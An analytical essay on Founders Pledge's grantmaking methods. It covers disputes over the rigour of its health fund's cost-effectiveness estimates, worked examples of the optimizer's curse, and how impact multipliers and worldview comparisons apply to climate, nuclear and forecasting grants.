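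Lerner, writing as research director of Founders Pledge (FP), called Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) evaluation thorough but doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass it. He asked whether a funder must spend a lot of time on a precise estimate before calling a grant cost-effective, whether the calculation alone should decide, and whether maximising the calculated value of each grant is the best way to run a programme. FP answered no to all three, while he thought GWWC's approach implied yes.

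Lerner argued that trying to be as certain about small grants as GiveWell is about its own would leave less time to find new ones, and that young charities might close or fail to grow in the meantime. FP's guidelines for how long researchers should spend on a grant depend on what else they could do with the time. Lerner accepted that this policy would allow some human error. He said FP should make fewer mistakes, but that making some did not show a lack of rigour. Whitfield agreed that rough estimates could be good enough, but wrote that by FP's own standard a cautious calculation should show a grant clearing 10x, and that the three checks did not show this.

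Lerner objected that relying on calculation alone leads funders to overlook whatever is hard to count. FP let such considerations count for or against a grant, and he felt that GWWC had given them too little weight. Whitfield replied that his team had read the full evaluations and that the calculations looked decisive in practice. The fund made grants only when they scored above 10x, and he knew of no proposal above that score that it would have rejected. This is a strong reply, because a funder can't excuse a mistaken score by pointing to unquantified benefits if the score determines which grants are eligible.

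Whitfield accepted that a risk-neutral programme should tolerate some unsuccessful grants, which was why his team had checked three grants and stayed open to recommending the fund after finding problems in the first.

Lerner and Bettle both thought that the fund's record should carry more weight than three spot checks. Bettle, who by then worked at GiveWell and took responsibility for most of the errors, listed about 20 grants since January 2023. She did not consider any of them a miss so far, though many were too recent to judge, and some of the charities had later won GiveWell's support. Whitfield thought the successes might not continue under a new researcher and came from a limited supply, since several of the charities had started in the same incubator. GiveWell's later support is reassuring about FP's judgement, because a more careful evaluator liked the same charity, but it doesn't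 show what the grant achieved.

Speed clearly matters in some cases. After a freeze in aid funding in January 2025, Founders Pledge ran a Rapid Response Fund that raised more than $13 million in six months for 13 programmes. Founders Pledge projects that the grants will save 4,718 lives, at about $2,800 each. A slower fund might have found better programmes but reached them after they had closed. But the $2,800 figure is itself a quick estimate for programmes that Founders Pledge chose because they looked good, so it is open to the same doubt as the 10x figure.

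### Why rough estimates run high

This problem is called the optimizer's curse. Options that a funder picks for their high estimates tend to turn out worse than estimated, because options are more likely to be picked when errors inflate their estimates. A Forum user called Tanae raised the problem with Lerner during the StrongMinds dispute. When Tanae adjusted GiveWell's estimates for their uncertainty, New Incentives, which pays families to vaccinate their children, fell from second place to last among GiveWell's top charities. Tanae expected the estimate for StrongMinds to be even more uncertain.

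The adjustment moves each estimate towards the value of a typical proposal, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose a typical proposal is worth 5x, and the errors in the estimates are as large as the real differences between proposals. On average, half the gap between an estimate and 5x is then error, so the best guess for a proposal estimated at 12x is 5 + 0.5 × (12 − 5) = 8.5x. A funder with a 10x bar should require an estimate of at least 15x.

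Tanae concluded that even a risk-neutral evaluator should make this correction, and that wanting GiveWell's level of confidence does not imply risk aversion. This is the most serious problem for Lerner's position because it applies even if his premise is accepted. Lerner had tried this sort of adjustment on StrongMinds' data but preferred the Happier Lives Institute's method because it used more of the evidence.

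In the GWWC thread, a commenter called Jason illustrated the curse with two imaginary evaluators, ResourceHeavy and QuickMover. Each funds the 16 highest-scoring of 100 grants, whose true values all lie between 10.00 and 10.09 units. ResourceHeavy measures them exactly. QuickMover makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3, so it funds the 16 grants it overestimates most and reports that they are worth 13 or more, averaging about 14.6. These errors do no harm here because the grants are nearly identical, and QuickMover saves a lot of time.

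Errors do harm when the grants really differ. Suppose their true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the funder again picks the top 16 of 100:

| Standard deviation of errors | Average estimate for the 16 | True average of the 16 | Proposals needed for a true average of 14.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 13.2 | about 390 |
| 6 | 20.1 | 12.0 | about 16,000 |

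As the errors grow, the chosen grants look better but are actually worse. The last column gives the number of proposals an error-prone funder would have to examine to do as well as a perfect one. If a quick assessment takes a tenth of the time of an exact one, the quick funder can examine 1,000 proposals while the exact funder examines 100. The quick funder's 16 grants would have a true average of 15.3 with errors of 3, so Lerner's policy would do better than exact assessment, but with errors of 6 the average would be 13.3 and his policy would do worse. The calculation assumes that 1,000 equally promising proposals exist, which is doubtful if Whitfield is right about the limited supply.

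Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, pointed out that the curse matters less when the real differences between grants are large compared with the errors. He added that good analyses use cautious inputs to establish the minimum conditions for a grant to be worth making. Both points help FP in principle. But a mistake that turns 12x into 42x is large, and three spot checks are too few to show how common such mistakes were.

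### From health to catastrophic risks

Health funders have a fair chance of discovering their mistakes, because researchers can run a trial or GiveWell can study the same charity later. Townsend had much less information when he assessed a catastrophic-risk fund for GWWC (*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, 2023). Experts often disagreed about whether a grant was positive or negative, it was hard to find direct evidence of what any intervention had achieved, and much of the work was too new to have a track record.

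Lerner's appeal to past successes therefore carries over badly. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a Forum post from 2026, advises large donors to put their riskier money into funds that make enough grants to survive a high failure rate. That is sensible, but a funder learns little from a large portfolio if nobody can tell which grants failed. A poor health grant usually wastes money, but a badly judged policy grant can also raise the risk it was meant to lower, a possibility Lerner allowed for in his lobbying simulation.

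Correcting for the optimizer's curse is also harder. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who showed that when some estimates are much less reliable than others, picking the highest can predictably mean picking the wrong option. The commenter feared this might happen when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers.

In the earlier example, the 12x health proposal had a corrected value of 8.5x. Suppose a catastrophic-risk grant has an estimate of 100x, with errors ten times as large. If the true values of such grants vary no more than those of health grants, the corrected value is about 6x and the health grant is better. If their true values vary ten times as widely, the corrected value is about 52x. Health funders can use past results to judge which assumption is closer to the truth, but funders of work on nuclear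 war mostly can't.

Forum user huw noticed that GWWC seemed to treat health funds and catastrophic-risk funds differently. It had recommended two catastrophic-risk funds despite having limited information and little expertise, then turned down FP's health fund over specific errors. Michael Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, answered that GWWC's aim was to find the best available option for each donor's worldview, and that the usual arguments for cost-effectiveness come from global health and don't clearly generalise. ElliotJDavies disagreed, arguing that funders who hope for rare, large successes still have to estimate how large and how likely those successes are, and how much they depend on the funder's money. Huw's comparison also suggests that funds have an incentive not to write down their calculations, since doing so gives reviewers more to find fault with.

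Lerner's argument about researchers' time depends heavily on the size of the grant. In the $100,000 example, two weeks of research was worth $150,000. At the same odds, it would be worth $4.5 million for a $3 million grant, the amount FP's members gave to start IBBIS. Few searches for new proposals could be worth as much. But this assumes that the research would reveal the grant's true value. If experts would disagree just as much after two weeks of work on an arms-control project, the research is worth nothing to the decision. A colleague could still catch an extra zero by rereading the spreadsheet, which takes an hour or two and works equally well in any field.

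## Catastrophic risks and comparisons across causes

Lerner's most direct Forum comments on a catastrophic risk come from an argument about nuclear war. Nathan Young, another Forum user, had written that the long-term future would probably be fine if 1,000 to 10,000 people survived a disaster. Lerner replied that people often assume this and should defend it better. Losing 99.9999 per cent of humanity would leave about 8,000 people, and he thought a species reduced to so few faces a serious risk of dying out.

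Young put the chance of recovery at 60 to 90 per cent. He cited an estimate by Luisa Rodriguez that about 300 people would be enough to rebuild the human race. He argued that survivors would badly want to live and that humans are far more capable than other animals. He also regarded a few thousand survivors as close to the worst case, since he expected hundreds of millions to live through a real nuclear war. He asked why anyone should assume Lerner's view instead of his.

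Lerner answered that nobody should assume either view. Wrongly ruling out an extinction risk on thin evidence could be disastrous, so he thought nuclear war deserved "some attention" as a possible cause of extinction. This argument alone would cover almost anything, because few things have been shown to be safe, so Lerner limited it to the very few things that could kill very large numbers of people. He would not treat bad zoning laws as an extinction risk just because nobody can prove that they aren't one.

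Young's figures imply a 10 to 40 per cent chance that humanity never recovers, which doesn't justify ignoring the problem. But the risk of extinction also depends on how likely a war is to leave so few survivors. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the risk would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,500. If it were 1 in 100,000, the risk would be a hundred times lower. Neither of them estimated this chance, although it affects the risk more than the range they argued about.

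Lerner conceded that his argument did not show how nuclear war should rank against other extinction risks, and that the arguments for ranking it lower were strong. Young thought it should rank lower, perhaps much lower, but he could also see a case for more funding because nuclear weapons already exist, whereas the dangers from AI and engineered pandemics were more speculative. Lerner agreed that Young had given good reasons for a lower ranking, but added that some nuclear grants could still be highly effective, because a funder chooses between particular grants rather than whole fields.

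Christian Ruhl, then FP's senior researcher on catastrophic risks, gave nuclear security as an example in 2023. After the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from the field, only about $32 million a year of philanthropic money was left. Ruhl knew of just one unofficial dialogue between the United States and China on strategic nuclear issues, and estimated that another would cost about $250,000 a year. He thought funders could support such work without settling whether nuclear war could cause extinction. This makes it more plausible that cheap opportunities exist, but the price of a dialogue doesn't show how much it lowers the chance of war.

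### What a forecasting grant buys

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch argued against paying for better forecasts, which funders might do when they can't estimate a risk. Abramovitch, who ranked first on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He could not point to decisions that were demonstrably better as a result, whereas he credited the Against Malaria Foundation with saving about 200,000 lives. He argued that funders who justify risky grants by the hope of a few big successes also have to stop when the successes don't come.

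Lerner replied in a personal capacity, noting that FP had made many forecasting grants. He agreed that forecasting's status among effective altruists had outrun the evidence. But he wasn't sure that they had spent too much, and he firmly disagreed that enough time had passed to judge the results. He also thought the debate mixed up four kinds of grant:

- Calibration grants pay for techniques that make forecasts more accurate.
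- Diffusion grants spread the practice, for example by supporting new platforms.
- Capacity grants establish formal forecasting inside influential institutions.
- Public-goods grants support organisations whose forecasts other people find useful.

Lerner was most sceptical about calibration. He knew of no important institution that could usefully act differently on a forecast of 65 per cent than on one of 63 per cent. Suppose a government can pay for a precaution that would prevent a $1 billion loss if a crisis occurs. Correcting the forecast of the crisis from 63 to 65 per cent changes the decision, and so has value, only if the precaution costs between $630 million and $650 million. Even then, the expected gain is at most $20 million. Lerner accepted that financial firms could profit from such small gains in accuracy, but said that if they were really so useful, good forecasters would be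 paid much more.

His example is less persuasive for rare events. Two percentage points make little difference at 63 per cent, but a rise from 1 to 3 per cent triples the expected loss. In the invented health-policy campaign, the funder's choice depended on whether the chance of success was above 2.5 per cent. Accurate estimates of low probabilities could therefore be valuable to a funder of work on catastrophes, though their accuracy is hard to verify. It would take thousands of resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly gives events a 1-in-1,000 chance from one who gives the same estimate when the true chance is 1 in 500.

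Lerner thought the best case for forecasting grants was that they could make institutions think more carefully. He had investigated a large FP grant that started a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed regarded good forecasts as something like a by-product, and saw the main benefit in the work needed to produce them: asking useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open, breaking an argument into parts and making different people's judgments comparable. An institution can track this work with Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happens.

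That is a plausible reason to fund the think tank, but it doesn't fully answer Abramovitch. An institution could improve its Brier scores and still make the same decisions, and interviews about what forecasting is good for can't show that decisions improved. Abramovitch agreed that people use "forecasting" to mean many things, and said he wanted to single out prediction markets and forecasts based on human judgment. The think tank's work seems to fall into the second group.

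The most detailed defence came from Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that he couldn't give many details because of confidentiality. His best public example was a call for proposals on AI benchmarks by the funder Coefficient Giving. One of the institute's tournaments had predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and Rosenberg said the funder told him this had played a role in the call. He also admitted that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it, which is a fair warning but doesn't show whether Rosenberg's example is true.

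Decision-making under deep uncertainty, a school of planning that grew out of work at the RAND Corporation and in the US military from the late 1980s, largely does without such probabilities. Its practitioners test a plan against many possible futures, identify the assumptions that would make it fail, and prefer plans that do reasonably well in most of them. They would be more interested in what could push the campaign's chance of success below 2.5 per cent than in the exact figure. Lerner's approach is closer to conventional risk analysis. He once asked on the Forum whether anyone had assessed the existential risk from AI with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how separate failures combine into a disaster. One reply linked to a fault tree, and another suggested a report that gave probabilities without using a standard formal method.

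### Comparing grants by their multipliers

Founders Pledge's climate team, chiefly Johannes Ackva, has developed a method for choosing between grants when their value is unknown. It uses impact multipliers, which are features of a grant, such as neglectedness or policy influence, that should scale its impact relative to an ordinary grant in the same field. The organization's *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* describes the aim as "confidence in impact differentials". A funder can be more confident about which of two grants is better than about the value of either.

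Suppose a funder is comparing two hypothetical grants, one to a solar campaign and one to a geothermal campaign. Estimates of the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide might differ by a factor of ten, but the harm is the same whichever campaign prevents the tonne, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose also that a dollar achieves three times as much in geothermal because fewer donors fund it, and that the geothermal campaign is twice as likely to succeed because a suitable bill is already under discussion. If these advantages are independent, they multiply, and the geothermal grant is worth six times as much. Each estimate might be off by a factor of two in either direction. Independent errors partly offset each other, so the likely range for the comparison is roughly 2 to 16, all of which favors geothermal.

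When factors are correlated, the funder has to consider them jointly. Ackva argues that this matters for clean power sources that can run in any weather, such as geothermal and nuclear. Weak grids or poor energy storage could hold back wind and solar without affecting these sources, and climate damage would be worse in a future where wind and solar had stalled. Setting aside the earlier advantages, suppose these two futures are equally likely:

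| Future | Damage per tonne | Tonnes prevented per dollar, solar | Tonnes prevented per dollar, geothermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar spread quickly | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Wind and solar stall | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying the averages gives both campaigns a value of 6. Calculating the value in each future and then averaging gives 4 for solar and 8 for geothermal, because geothermal does most of its good in the futures where the damage is worst.

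Ackva has used multipliers to defend absolute estimates too. He started with a cost of about $100 per tonne of emissions prevented by direct and fairly certain means. Advocacy might do ten times better, and focusing on innovation, avoiding long-lived fossil infrastructure or attracting other donors might bring another tenfold improvement, lowering the cost to about $1 per tonne. After allowing for the chance that a project fails or would have found money elsewhere, he settled on a range of roughly $0.10 to $10 per tonne.

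Multiplying in this way makes it easy to count the same advantage twice. If advocacy is ten times better mainly because it increases government spending on innovation, a second factor of ten for innovation repeats the first, and the true cost is closer to $10 than $1. Similarly, if donors avoid a field because the work rarely succeeds, an estimate that includes a multiplier for neglectedness must also include a lower chance of success.

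This problem underlies a dispute that Lerner joined in early 2026 with a Forum comment. In *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake*, a Forum user named Matthew criticised FP and another climate charity adviser, Giving Green, for supporting nuclear power. He argued that high construction costs make reactors uncompetitive and that advocacy can do little about them. He calculated that 17 per cent of the grants he examined were specifically for nuclear power, or 46 per cent including related work. He asked FP to retract an old calculation for the Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group, and to stop claiming costs of $1 per tonne or less without a calculation others could verify. He suggested using the destruction of waste refrigerant gases, at about $20 per tonne, as a benchmark.

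Ackva replied that the 46 per cent was misleading, because by the same method 49 per cent of FP's climate grants supported geothermal. FP had made only one grant solely for nuclear power in 2024 and 2025. He saw nuclear power as one bet among many, useful if wind and solar fell short, and pointed out that China still builds reactors quickly. He also thought donors neglected it for cultural reasons, since environmental philanthropy has roots in the anti-nuclear movement. That neglect would justify a neglectedness multiplier only if the cultural explanation is right, and Matthew thought donors neglected nuclear power because the money would do little good.

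Lerner wrote that Matthew's responses did not address the main disagreement or the misrepresentations FP saw in the post. He wasn't sure why Matthew hadn't contacted FP before publishing, and he had asked Ackva to stop replying to save the team's time. Matthew had contacted Giving Green, which persuaded him to correct several errors and agreed to add nuclear power's cost to its report as a counterargument. Lerner's request to Ackva fits his general view of researchers' time, but it left the request for a verifiable calculation unanswered in that thread.

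Ackva and a colleague presented the method at EA Global London in 2026. Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* says that climate funders have never had the randomised trials available in global health. Founders Pledge describes the method as suited to work whose effects are indirect and may take decades, where funders choose from an almost endless number of possible bets. Nuclear security fits that description well. Ruhl recommended multipliers for catastrophic risks in 2023, when a commenter asked how to judge a grant that has to influence research, then policymakers, then the risk itself. Ruhl thought funders should compare such grants with each other, and that absolute estimates were more practical in global health.

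Ackva also doubted that any nuclear grantmaker would consider a hundredfold improvement on direct action implausible. In climate, a funder can apply that multiplier to a rough price for direct action of $100 per tonne, but nobody sells a known reduction in the chance of nuclear war, so there is no equivalent price to start from. The method could still help a funder choose between two nuclear grants, because the harm of a war would cancel out, but it can't compare either grant with malaria nets.

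### Three worldviews

FP has mostly avoided such comparisons. It sorts donor priorities into three worldviews (current generations, animal welfare and the long-term future) and focuses on finding the best options within each. Evidence might persuade a donor who wants to cure one disease to fund another, but it can't settle how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a child's, or how much to care about people who don't exist yet. This approach therefore suits an organisation whose members make their own decisions.

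Choosing a less effective cause may forgo much of the good a grant could do. Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* says that the top charities working on a problem can be 10, 100 or sometimes 1,000 times as effective as the rest. Vasco Grilo has argued that the gaps between causes are as wide. He estimated that Founders Pledge's climate fund was 3.28 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, assuming that it prevents 3.41 tonnes of emissions per dollar. He estimated that corporate campaigns for chicken welfare were 1,440 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

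Grilo considered the estimate for the climate fund too speculative to conclude that the fund was more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. He was much more confident about the chicken campaigns. On his figures, they are about 440 times as cost-effective as the climate fund, so they would still be about four times as cost-effective if a chicken's welfare mattered only one hundredth as much as he assumed.

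Ackva suspected that such gaps largely reflect how much risk each field accepts. A campaign to change company policy has more leverage than handing out nets, whatever the cause. Grilo replied that Open Philanthropy also seeks leverage in its grants for human welfare, and that the campaigns would still be about 720 times as cost-effective as those grants. He took the grants to be twice as good as GiveWell's charities. Ackva, who manages a climate fund, accepted that an extra donation to help farmed animals would do more good than one for the climate.

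Lerner agreed that Grilo had made many good points. FP's research team had discussed these topics "on and off in a fairly unstructured way", and Lerner wasn't sure what it would do next. His reply was candid, but it leaves a gap in his case for "best" giving. FP regards helping a member give somewhat better to American schools as value drift, yet it will help a member find the best climate grant even though the fund's manager thinks animal charities would do more good.

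Catastrophic risks matter to more than one worldview, because a nuclear war would kill people who are alive today. When FP launched its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, it argued that donors who care mainly about current generations and donors who care about the distant future would often support the same projects. Whether they would agree on a particular nuclear grant depends on how much it reduces the chance of war, which nobody can measure. If a good health charity saves a life for every $5,000, a $1 million donation saves 200 people. A nuclear grant of the same size would match that in expectation if it cut the chance of a war that kills a billion people by 1 in 5 million. If it cut the chance by only 1 in 50 million, it would save 20 lives in expectation, and a donor who counts only people alive today should choose the health charity.

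### The fund's recent grants

The fund has continued to make grants without settling such comparisons. In May 2025 it gave $400,000 to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute, according to Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026). The nuclear consortium has since gained a fifth partner, the Global Challenges Foundation, and Founders Pledge planned a second call for proposals for spring 2026. In the first half of 2026 the fund also put more than $1 million into reducing risks from frontier AI.

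Donors have been able to give to the fund through Giving What We Can (GWWC) since at least 2023, but GWWC does not appear to have evaluated it. A reviewer could check the fund's multipliers much as GWWC checked the health fund's calculations, by looking for advantages that FP counted twice or for neglected fields that other funders had good reason to avoid.
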